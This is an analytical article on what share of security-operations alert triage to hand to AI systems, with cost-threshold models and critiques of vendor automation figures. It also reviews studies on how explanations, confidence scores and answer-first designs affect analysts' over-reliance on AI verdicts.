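A SOC that buys an AI triage system has to choose what share of decisions to automate long before anyone runs a trial comparing different splits. Vendors offer figures, mostly between 80% and 98%, but none of the figures below comes from such a trial. The best share also depends on how suspicious a SOC's alerts are and how much harm a missed attack would do, so a percentage that suits one SOC can be badly wrong for another.

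### Where the percentages come from

The popular 80/20 split has no clear source in research. One 90% figure dates from August 2023, when Torq, which sells security automation, announced an AI agent called Socrates. Torq's chief executive, Ofer Smadari, expected AI to resolve 90% of Tier 1 and Tier 2 tickets by itself. This was a forecast, made when only selected customers could use the agent. In the same announcement, a manager at the security company SentinelOne said that Torq's workflows "assisted and accelerated" about 80% of its alerts, but analysts may still have decided every one of them.

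Torq has since used similar numbers for other quantities. On one product page, it promises to automate 90% of Tier 1 tasks and remediate 95% of cases, and its *The AI SOC Analyst That Offloads 90%+ of Tier-1 Cases* contains two more figures. Three other vendors give figures of 95% or more: UnderDefense in *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026), Darktrace in *Cyber AI Analyst Solution Brief* and Intezer in *The AI SOC platform*.

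| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Torq, 90% | Tier 1 and Tier 2 tickets resolved | A chief executive's forecast |
| Torq, about 80% | Alerts that its workflows assist | One customer's estimate |
| Torq, 90% | Tier 1 tasks | None given |
| Torq, 95% | Cases remediated | None given |
| Torq, over 95% | Tier 1 analysts' workload | Credited to IDC, a research firm |
| Torq, 100% | Tier 1 alerts "handled" | One customer's statement |
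| UnderDefense, over 95% | Investigations closed as false positives | The company's own operations |
| Darktrace, 96% | Alerts handled automatically | The company's own benchmarks |
| Intezer, over 98% | Alerts not passed to a person | The company's own customers |

These quantities measure different things. Suppose a SOC gets 900 simple alerts that take a minute each and 100 hard ones that take half an hour each. Software that closes all the simple ones settles 90% of the alerts but saves only 23% of the analysts' hours. If software instead automated 90% of the steps in every investigation but left the verdict to an analyst, it would settle no alerts.

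Software's share of decisions can also rise when a SOC's detection gets worse. If software closes 700 of 1,000 alerts, its share is 70%. If a badly written rule then adds 9,000 obviously harmless alerts and the software closes those too, its share rises to 97%, although analysts still have the same 300 alerts to judge.

UnderDefense gives more evidence than most. For two weeks, one customer's analysts and the company's AI separately judged the same 12,000 investigations, and they agreed on 99.3%. The company doesn't break down the remaining disagreements, of which there were about 84. If the analysts found 5% of the cases worth pursuing, or 600, the AI could have dismissed 14% of those and still reached 99.3%.

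Automation can remove a high percentage of false positives and still miss many attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. When used as a filter, a model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks.

### The 98/2 claim

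The most precise ratio comes from Intezer's report on more than 25 million alerts. According to The Hacker News (2026), Intezer's product investigated these alerts, escalated less than 2% of them to analysts and reached 98% verdict accuracy. The ratio is therefore the escalation rate of one vendor's product.

In another article, The Hacker News describes the same numbers as research showing that AI can resolve 98% of alerts and that less than 2% warrant human review. To support this much stronger claim, people would have to reinvestigate a sample of the closed alerts without seeing the product's verdicts. Schonberg (2026), a product marketing manager at Intezer, mentions no such check in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, the company's announcement of the report.

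The ratio has also changed. In November 2025, TechIntelPro's *Intezer Launches Forensic AI SOC* (2025) put the escalated share at under 4%, and Intezer has used the same figure on its website. The stated accuracy was already 98%. The product may have improved, or its customers' alerts may have changed. In either case, the 2% is a poor guide to how much human review SOCs in general need.

A product with 98% accuracy could also miss many attacks. Schonberg's typical organisation gets 450,000 alerts a year, so 2% would be 9,000 wrong verdicts. About 50 real threats a year start as low-severity alerts. Schonberg describes these as nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, which implies roughly 5,000 incidents a year. If each came from a single alert, software that closed every alert unread would be right 98.9% of the time. Intezer's product presumably finds far more attacks than that, but we can't tell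 from its accuracy figure.

Some of Schonberg's other numbers are hard to interpret. Schonberg describes the figure of almost 2% for endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines) once as the share of incidents that began as low-severity alerts, and once as the share of low-severity alerts that were real incidents. These two shares could be very different. The report's broader point is still reasonable, because some attacks do start with alerts that busy teams never open, and software that investigates every alert could find attacks that people would miss.

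The Hacker News then compares the 98/2 ratio with human thought, crediting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the finding that 95% of thinking is fast and automatic and 5% is slow and deliberate. It calls the two ratios "almost identical" and concludes that a good SOC mirrors the mind.

The likeness is a coincidence at best. Thoughts have no agreed unit for counting, and the article cites no measurement of them. The alert ratio depends on the detection rules, so switching off one noisy rule would change it without affecting any decision that needs a person. Many lopsided ratios look like 95/5. Intezer's older 96/4 ratio was a closer match, but moving away from it by escalating fewer alerts is no reason to think the product got worse. Even a perfect match wouldn't be a reason to copy the mind, since much of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* is about the mistakes that fast thinking causes.

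### When is one alert worth a person's time?

A better approach is to start with a single alert and ask whether reviewing it is worth the cost. This takes four quantities:

- p is the chance that the alert is malicious.
- h is the chance that a reviewer catches the attack if it is.
- L is the average loss from missing it.
- c is the cost of the review.

If nobody reviews the alert, the expected loss is pL. If somebody does, the SOC pays c and still suffers the loss when the alert is malicious and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − h)L. Review is cheaper when:

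c + p(1 − h)L < pL

Moving the terms around gives the rule:

p × h × L > c

Suppose a review costs $10, a reviewer would catch 80% of attacks, and a missed attack costs $5,000 on average. An alert with a 1% chance of being malicious is worth reviewing, because the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $40. With a 0.1% chance, the expected saving is only $4, so the machine should close the alert.

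L is an average over all misses, including those that do no harm. It is small if other alerts would soon expose the same intruder, as they did for nearly all of AACT's misses at Sophos. The value of h depends on how the SOC arranges the review. In the phishing trial, h was higher when analysts couldn't see the agent's wrong verdict, so hiding verdicts makes more alerts worth reviewing. The rule leaves out the harm from reviewers' own false alarms, but a SOC can add that harm to c.

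Statisticians often write the rule as a threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Sending an alert to a person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the effort goes to waste if the alert is harmless. Closing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The SOC should therefore send it to a person when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The two versions agree if C_FP is c, the cost of one wasted review, and C_FN is hL − c, the average saving from reviewing a malicious alert minus the cost of the review. The threshold is then c / (hL), as in the first rule.

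Neither formula includes the decision share, which is the fraction of alerts that fall below the threshold. A SOC can't calculate that fraction without data on its own alerts.

### The same rule in two SOCs

Suppose two SOCs, A and B, each receive 1,000 alerts and use a system that accurately estimates how likely each alert is to be malicious.

| Chance that an alert is malicious | Alerts in SOC A | Alerts in SOC B |
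|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 700 | 400 |
| 3% | 200 | 300 |
| 15% | 80 | 200 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 |
| Expected number of malicious alerts | 35 | 120 |

The next table applies the threshold at three costs of a miss. For simplicity, it assumes that people catch every attack they review, so the only missed attacks are in alerts the machine closes.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Review alerts above | SOC A: machine closes | SOC A: expected misses | SOC B: machine closes | SOC B: expected misses |
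|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 90% | 7.4 | 70% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 70% | 1.4 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With the same alerts and software, SOC A should therefore automate 90%, 70% or none of its decisions, depending only on how harmful a miss would be. A business that risks at most a few hours of downtime and a hospital whose systems keep patients alive could rightly automate very different shares of their decisions.

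Now suppose SOC B copies SOC A's 90% because it works well there. To reach 90%, SOC B's machine has to close the 200 alerts that each have a 15% chance of being malicious. This spares analysts 170 false alarms but raises expected misses from about 10 to about 40. Even if a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 30 extra misses are as bad as 300 false alarms, so the change leaves SOC B worse off.

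The rule depends on accurate estimates of p. At 100 to 1, SOC A closes its 700 least suspicious alerts because they have a 0.2% chance of being malicious and the threshold is just under 1%. If their true chance were 1%, people should review all of them, and closing them would miss seven attacks instead of one or two. Telling 0.2% from 1% takes hundreds of careful reviews, and a vendor's overall accuracy figure won't help. A SOC that fixes the share at 70% has the same problem, because it makes the same assumption about its alerts without writing it down.

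### Targets for missed attacks

Some recent projects set a reliability target and let it determine the share of decisions that are automated. *REFINE* (2026) develops written instructions for an agent that dismisses false positives. By default, every alert goes to an analyst. The aim is to maximize the accuracy of the agent's verdicts while keeping recall at 100%, so the agent closes only as many alerts as it can without missing an attack.

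Taken literally, this condition means that no benefit from automation could justify a single missed attack. In SOC A, where even the least suspicious group contains an attack or two, the machine couldn't close any alerts. In practice, a team can require only that the agent misses nothing in a test. If it catches all of 100 test attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. The condition is still a more sensible goal than a percentage of alerts, because it concerns missed attacks, which are what the SOC fears.

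The share also depends on which system a SOC buys, even when the systems are equally accurate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' medical records. Each system answered a clinical question and stated its confidence, and a policy then determined which answers a clinician should check. For each system, the study looked for the cheapest policy that met a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on new cases.

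Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases by themselves. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The amount of review depends on how well a system's mistakes can be distinguished from its correct answers, so that reviewers can concentrate on the mistakes. These were medical audits, and 76% is a modest target, but the reasoning should apply equally to triage. A SOC that changes its AI supplier may need a new split even if the alerts and the advertised accuracy stay the same.

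Canale's simulation shows a third way to limit misses, by fixing the kinds of alert that the model may close. Every alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 goes straight to analysts. The model assesses the rest, but can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. With these limits and Google's Gemini 4, the whole system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. Four fifths of the attacks it detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model dismissed none of the other 25.

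That is much better than dismissing a third of them, but 25 attacks are too few to show that the limits are safe. When Canale repeated the test on three newly generated simulations, the model dismissed four attacks. The system also found just 17% of attacks whose types Canale had kept out of the tuning. Much of that failure happens during detection, before triage, so no division of the alerts between analysts and the model would fix it.

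### Is the best share somewhere in the middle?

The equations in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) don't support its conclusion that the best amount of human review lies between none and all. The paper recommends this "interior optimum" as a design target for SOCs.

In the model, three detectors with some help from AI flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a fraction r of the flagged alerts, chosen at random. They confirm 90% of the attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless alerts. Software acts automatically on every alert that they don't review. With these values, the equations simplify to:

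attacks acted on = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10r)

harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95r)

Aljumaily and colleagues report that raising review from 12% to 100% lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5% and false alarms from 12.6% to 0.7%. They present this as a trade-off with a best point in the middle, but their formulas for both rates are linear in the amount of review. If the harm from each miss and each false alarm is constant, total harm is also linear, so it is lowest at one end of the range.

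The table works this out for 10,000 events, 2% of them attacks, as in the paper. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Flagged alerts reviewed | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 1,721 |
| Half | 13 | 736 | 866 | 2,040 |
| All | 23 | 70 | 299 | 2,358 |

The total loss from reviewing half the alerts is always exactly halfway between the loss from reviewing all of them and the loss from reviewing none. Full review is best if a miss is less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm, and no review is best if it is worse than that. Counting the analysts' time would move that threshold, but the loss would still change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed.

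Aljumaily and colleagues find that people should review less when misses are more harmful because they assume the software acts on every alert the analysts don't see. Under that assumption, a reviewer can stop a false alarm or wrongly dismiss an attack, but can never find an attack that the software would otherwise have missed. They acknowledge that this assumption is why detection falls with more review. In most AI triage, the software closes the alerts that nobody reviews, so review can only add to the attacks caught.

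A more useful equation in the paper specifies the level of suspicion at which the AI should pass an alert to an analyst, given the costs and a limit on the analysts' time. Aljumaily and colleagues write that they solve it numerically, but they don't do so in any of their three experiments. The solution would be a cutoff for individual alerts, much like the rule above, and would determine the share of alerts reviewed. Their equation for setting a detector's alarm level is the C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) threshold in a different form.

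The best share of alerts for people to review can lie somewhere between none and all. In SOC A, reviewing the most suspicious 10% was best when a miss counted as much as ten false alarms. This happens because alerts differ and people review the most suspicious ones first, so each further review finds less. Analysts who get tired as their workload grows would have a similar effect. Aljumaily and colleagues list the assumptions of random selection and constant accuracy among their limitations. A model without those assumptions might well have its optimum in the middle, but the optimum would be different for each SOC.

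### Does more autonomy pay?

An economic model seems to support automating as large a share of decisions as possible. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) estimated when a SOC would recover the cost of adopting a language model. It found that most arrangements lose money, and that the best way to make one profitable is to reduce the work analysts have to do on the language model's answers.

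Their formula compares the time analysts spend on a task with and without the model:

time with AI / time without = Eη + (1 − E)(1 + β)

E is the share of answers that are right. η is the fraction of the normal time that an analyst still spends when the answer is right, including time spent checking it. If the answer is wrong, the analyst redoes the whole task, and β is the time already wasted on the bad answer. Casoria and colleagues set η and β to 0.75 in their cautious case.

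With those values, a model that is right 92% of the time saves 17% of the analysts' time. At 75% accuracy it saves no time, and at 58% it adds 17% to their work. A 17% saving is small, since a SOC also has to pay for training, new procedures and software. In the cautious case, only the most accurate models were reliably profitable, and only if set-up costs were below about 10% of the analysts' normal cost and there was little uncertainty about the other inputs. If analysts spent no time on correct answers, set-up costs could reach 80–90% of that normal cost.

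This is a strong financial argument for autonomy, but it takes almost no account of misses. The main results depend on the assumption that someone notices every wrong answer and redoes the work, even under full automation. Under that assumption, spending less time on checking is nearly always better. In practice, a SOC that stopped checking would save the same time but would also stop noticing mistakes.

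In a separate calculation, Casoria and colleagues take $10.22 million as the average cost of a US breach and find that full automation with their most accurate model pays only if undetected mistakes cause less than about one such breach every seven years. Their example SOC handles 208 alerts a day, so a model that is wrong on 8% of them makes nearly 17 mistakes a day, or about 42,500 in seven years. For full automation to pay, no more than one of those mistakes could go unnoticed and lead to a breach of average cost. That might be achievable, because most individual mistakes are harmless, but nobody has shown that it is.

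The model may also understate the benefits of AI triage. Its 208 alerts are those left from 1,000 after older software has handled the rest, and all of them are true positives. The calculation therefore mostly leaves out closing harmless alerts, which is the main job of the products described earlier. The accuracy figures come largely from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, and many of the models tested are now obsolete. A SOC using its own figures could get a very different answer about profit, but it would still need some limit on breaches before it could choose a share.

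### Changing the share during a shift

Even within one SOC, the best split may change from hour to hour. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system that sends people fewer alerts when they are busy. Its example is a submarine technician who helps to track ships and plan the use of weapons, and who would also watch a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices.

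The system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, so the technician would not need to wear sensors. More than 15 nearby vessels, three or more manoeuvres in an hour, or an open torpedo tube would each indicate a high workload. When the workload is high, the system would handle more of the minor alerts itself. For the remaining alerts, it could show the technician only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full check, or refer the case to specialists on shore if the submarine can communicate.

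A separate estimate covers exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are active. High exposure lowers the threshold for showing an alert, even if the technician is busy. Keeping the two estimates separate makes sense because a crew evading a torpedo with its communications off is extremely busy, but its systems are hard to hack.

This idea fits the review rule well, because a busy analyst's time is worth more, which raises c, and a distracted analyst catches less, which lowers h. If c doubles during a rush and h falls by half, the threshold c / (hL) becomes four times as high. In SOC A, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold would rise from about 1% to about 4%, and the machine's share would rise from 70% to 90%. The SOC would leave about six more attacks unreviewed, which is worse than having enough analysts but may be better than having exhausted ones skim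 everything. Many SOCs would also have options that a submarine lacks, such as calling in a colleague or holding the less urgent alerts for an hour.

The proposal is plausible but untested, and there is no evidence yet that it works better than a constant threshold. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict when people will review alerts badly, as a hypothesis, and their thresholds for a high workload are provisional. They recognise that if the system takes over more work when people are under pressure, people could start approving its decisions without thinking. They would therefore record every alert the system handles alone and regularly make people review some of them.

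### The best case for a fixed share

Fixed shares still have practical uses, most commonly when a team is short of staff. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey in which two thirds of SOC teams could not keep up with their alerts. If a team can review only 100 of 1,000 alerts, 90% will go without human review whatever the ideal threshold is. The best way to choose those 100 is to rank the alerts by how much a review would save for each minute it takes, then work down the list.

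Ndichu and colleagues list two studies on choosing alerts when analysts' capacity is limited. The first, from 2019, used only a simulation, while the second, from 2024, combined this kind of optimisation with machine learning and improved the handling of one organisation's real alert queue. Canale also sets a limit, judging each system by how many attacks it finds with no more than ten false positives a day.

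But a staffing budget fixes the number of hours analysts work rather than the share of alerts they review. If the number of alerts doubles and the team stays the same size, the unreviewed share rises from 90% to 95%. In Canale's simulation, making the company's network ten times larger with the same budget halved the share of attacks found. A manager who treats 90% as a design principle may not notice that it reflects a shortage of analyst time. In SOC B, reviewing another 200 alerts would find about 30 more attacks. At ten minutes per alert, that is a little over an hour of work per attack found, which is a good reason to hire another analyst.

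A fixed share also makes sense at the start of a rollout, when nobody knows how often the agent is wrong about this organisation's alerts. A SOC might let the agent close a random 10% of one familiar type of alert while analysts judge the rest. If the agent is far worse than expected, humans have still reviewed 90% of those alerts, and their findings give a rough idea of what the agent's 10% contained. The percentage is a temporary limit on the damage and should change when the results come in. The SOC should decide in advance what results would justify a larger share.

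The remaining use for a fixed split is as a quota for audits. In the survey for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 57% of respondents required a person to review every verdict before closing an alert, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, and 19% relied on the vendor's accuracy figures. Under the review rule alone, no one would review SOC A's least suspicious alerts if a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm. But the SOC has to review some of them to find out whether their chance of being malicious is 0.2%, and a busy team will probably put this off without a quota.

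Even for spot-checking closed alerts, a fixed number works better than a fixed percentage. If careful reviewers check 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the closed alerts are malicious, whether the SOC has closed 3,000 or 3 million. Checking 1% would mean reviewing 30 alerts in the first case, which is too few to learn much, and 30,000 in the second.

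## What reduces over-reliance in alert triage?

Analysts who review an AI triage system's verdicts add protection only if they catch some of its errors. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of planted attacks when shown a false "not malicious" verdict and 17% when shown no verdict. A good remedy would close most of that gap. Analysts could avoid over-reliance by ignoring the system, so the remedy should also leave them willing to accept correct verdicts.

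### Explanations

An explanation ought to make errors easier to find. If an agent labels the São Paulo sign-in harmless, with the explanation that the address belongs to the company's VPN, the analyst can check that claim instead of repeating the whole investigation.

Analysts want short explanations. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees asked for a brief reason, the suspicious indicators and the next steps, and rarely mentioned using detailed charts of what had influenced the model. Rastogi and colleagues used these comments to sketch a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much.

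Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. Rastogi and colleagues treat this as an argument for better explanations, but a persuasive explanation could also lead an analyst to accept a wrong verdict. One interviewee thought that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time about 60% of the time. The interviewee also expected to learn from experience when the information was wrong, but analysts seldom get that experience with missed attacks.

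The survey and interviews recorded what analysts like and trust, not whether explanations help them catch mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured accuracy among 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. One style, the counterfactual, described what would have to change for the AI to recommend something else, such as the source address not being on a threat list.

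| Style of explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence score with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The gap between the best and worst explanation styles is less than one alert per person, since 82% of four alerts is 3.3 and 65% is 2.6. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explaining a verdict is better than giving no explanation. Rajhans also gives no separate results for alerts on which the AI was wrong. Rajhans describes the trust questionnaire as a measure of "trust calibration", but it measures only how much people trusted the AI, not whether the AI deserved that trust.

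*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' trust in the AI separately from whether they caught its errors. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not SOC analysts. Each checked 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones, and the AI was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Everyone answered once before using the interface and again afterwards.

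| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Started wrong, and switched when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Started right, and held firm when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but the explanations seem to have done this by making people agree with the AI more, including when it was wrong. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, and the explanations seem to have brought people up to roughly that level.

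Participants trusted the two interfaces almost equally, with average ratings of 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot. A SOC that asked its staff which one they trusted would therefore not learn that people gave up right answers more often with the chatbot. With only 19 people in each group, part of the difference in how often they gave up right answers may be chance, but the fall from 57% to 11% is harder to attribute to chance.

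Explanations may work better when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. This fits the university SOC, where analysts started using the Companion once it attached screenshots of its lookups. Even then, they rarely challenged reassuring drafts. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts deleted the recommended action from 24 of the 40 "uncertain" drafts, 10 of the 30 "malicious" ones and none of the 38 "harmless" ones.

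### Confidence scores

Analysts could use confidence scores to find the verdicts that most need checking. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the alerts scored at 80% are malicious. A team can test this by grouping past alerts by score and counting the attacks in each group. If only half of the alerts scored at 80% were malicious, the team can fit a correction that turns 80% into 50% without retraining the model.

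Calibration describes groups of alerts and can't identify individual mistakes. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 10,000 alerts a 99% chance of being harmless, about 100 of them are attacks. If one alert in 100 is malicious, a system that gives every alert a 1% chance of being malicious is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help analysts choose which alerts to open.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated three displays using UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records with labelled attacks. They trained two common classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. Each simulated analyst was a fixed rule for escalating alerts, and no person looked at the displays.

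| Simulated display | The "analyst" escalates if | Logistic regression: missed attacks / false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Raw confidence score | The raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated score with a recommendation | The calibrated score is at least 9.1% | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

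The 9.1% cutoff comes from the cost threshold in the previous section, which treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that the third display greatly reduces missed attacks. But that display changes both the scores and the cutoff, and they did not test raw scores with the 9.1% cutoff or calibrated scores with the 50% cutoff. Much of the improvement may therefore come from escalating far more alerts, which doesn't require a display. They also add a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, with scores of 45–55%, even if they fall below the cutoff, but this rule can never apply with a 9.1% cutoff because all those scores are above it.

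The simulation's most important claim about people, that showing analysts a raw score makes them wait for 70% before they escalate, is also an assumption. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study to test the displays on 25 students and 15 practitioners, but left running it for future work. Their results are a good argument for choosing a cutoff by cost, but they don't show whether a score helps an analyst notice a wrong verdict.

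The evidence from real people on confidence scores is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which the scores helped people trust the model more appropriately. Rajhans's participants did worst with a score alone, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. The wording around a score may matter too, since Malamas and Koutras found that people accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones.

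### Answering before the machine does

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people stop and think before accepting an answer. A SOC could, for example, require analysts to commit to an answer before they see the agent's, so that they have their own to compare with it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One forcing design made people answer before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

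| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. One of the ordinary designs also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain, but this made no significant difference.

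Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. This loss roughly cancelled out the gain on meals where the AI was wrong, which were a quarter of the total, but a triage agent may be wrong far less often. If 1% of its "harmless" verdicts were wrong, the same rates would mean that analysts wrongly rejected about 26 more correct verdicts for every extra attack they caught. That would still be worthwhile where a missed attack is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody knows whether rates from a nutrition task apply to security alerts.

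The drone experiment raises a different doubt, because all of its participants answered first and many then abandoned a right answer. Even those who saw only a verdict kept their right answer just 57% of the time. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study were less easily misled, adopting between 8% and 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, perhaps because they knew their subject. For a SOC, the first answer may be most useful as a record. If it disagrees with the agent's verdict, a second analyst could review the alert, even if the first analyst then accepts the verdict.

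The main drawback is the added time. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours per 1,000 alerts. Answering first can add much more, because the analyst has to investigate before getting any help from the agent, and a clean triage of an impossible-travel alert takes five to ten minutes. A SOC that required this for every alert would lose most of the time it bought the agent to save. Answering first adds less time when the judgement is quick. In the earlier phishing example, hiding the verdicts on cleared emails raised review time from 32 hours to 40.

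*AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that such people benefited less from forcing designs on average.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had more success with 214 people who used AI to help with writing. Before judging a draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan for it. Others considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, and doing both seemed to bring no further benefit. For the São Paulo sign-in,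 the equivalent question might be whether the agent's list of VPN addresses is up to date.

Participants themselves thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch between preference and performance. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A SOC that picks a remedy by polling its analysts could easily pick the wrong one.

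### Evidence in place of a verdict

Software can also collect and organise the evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. ContextBuddy, an assistant that Singh and colleagues built to select relevant context, displays evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend an answer.

Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, tested ContextBuddy, a tool that selects data for each alert. Each person classified four alerts with all the available data and four with only the tool's selection. The selection raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the average time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. When participants could switch between the full data and the selection, accuracy was 65.4% again. This condition always came last, so participants may have been tired.

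The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that removing the verdict reduces over-reliance. Participants got evidence without a recommended answer in both main conditions, which differed in how much data they had to look through. Testing the idea properly would require another group that sees recommendations, some of them wrong.

Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one difficult kind of alert, harmless traffic that the model tended to confuse with an attack. Without the selection, nobody got these alerts right. ContextBuddy was right on only one of the three such alerts when it worked alone, so some of the seven people may have answered correctly because they had good evidence rather than because they recognized bad evidence.

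In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) first watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC think aloud as they carried out 400 investigations, including alerts from ten attacks that the researchers had injected. The analysts often skipped whole categories of evidence, and some jumped back and forth between tools.

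The researchers then built a tool with a tab for each of four categories of evidence. It fills in simple facts, prepares log searches and lets analysts tick off what they have checked, but gives no verdict. About a year later, four other junior analysts used it for 36 investigations of alerts from the first study. The table shows the share of investigations in which analysts collected each kind of evidence.

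| Evidence | Attacks, without the tool | Attacks, with it | Other alerts, without the tool | Other alerts, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects and whether it matters to this customer | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Earlier or related alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| What the affected computer was doing | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Signs of an attacker, such as a known malicious address | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

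Analysts with the tool needed a median of 5.5 steps to investigate an attack, compared with 8 without it. Simple harmless alerts sometimes took longer, because analysts kept looking after they had enough evidence to close them. One analyst had already found that no connection to the attacker had succeeded, but still checked whether the attacker's address was malicious.

The analysts looked at more information before deciding, which is encouraging evidence about complacency. But the evidence comes from only four people, who were compared with a different group. These four also saw no AI verdict, so the study doesn't show whether they would have searched as thoroughly with "harmless, high confidence" at the top of the screen.

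### Training and planted errors

New analysts at the SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied get two weeks of training, including eight theory sessions and practice on alerts with feedback from a senior analyst. Structured practice like this can improve ordinary triage. In an earlier evaluation that Kersten and colleagues cite, following a fixed order of checks raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. An analyst who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would then be right about 86% of the time.

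Neither result concerns training people to catch an AI's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' phishing-detector experiment, where feedback improved people's behaviour but a written description did not. This suggests that analysts should practise on wrong verdicts and be told which ones they missed, rather than attend a lecture on automation bias. But in Malamas and Koutras's study, people who noticed early errors stayed sceptical even after the tool improved, so training mostly on wrong verdicts could make analysts reject good advice.

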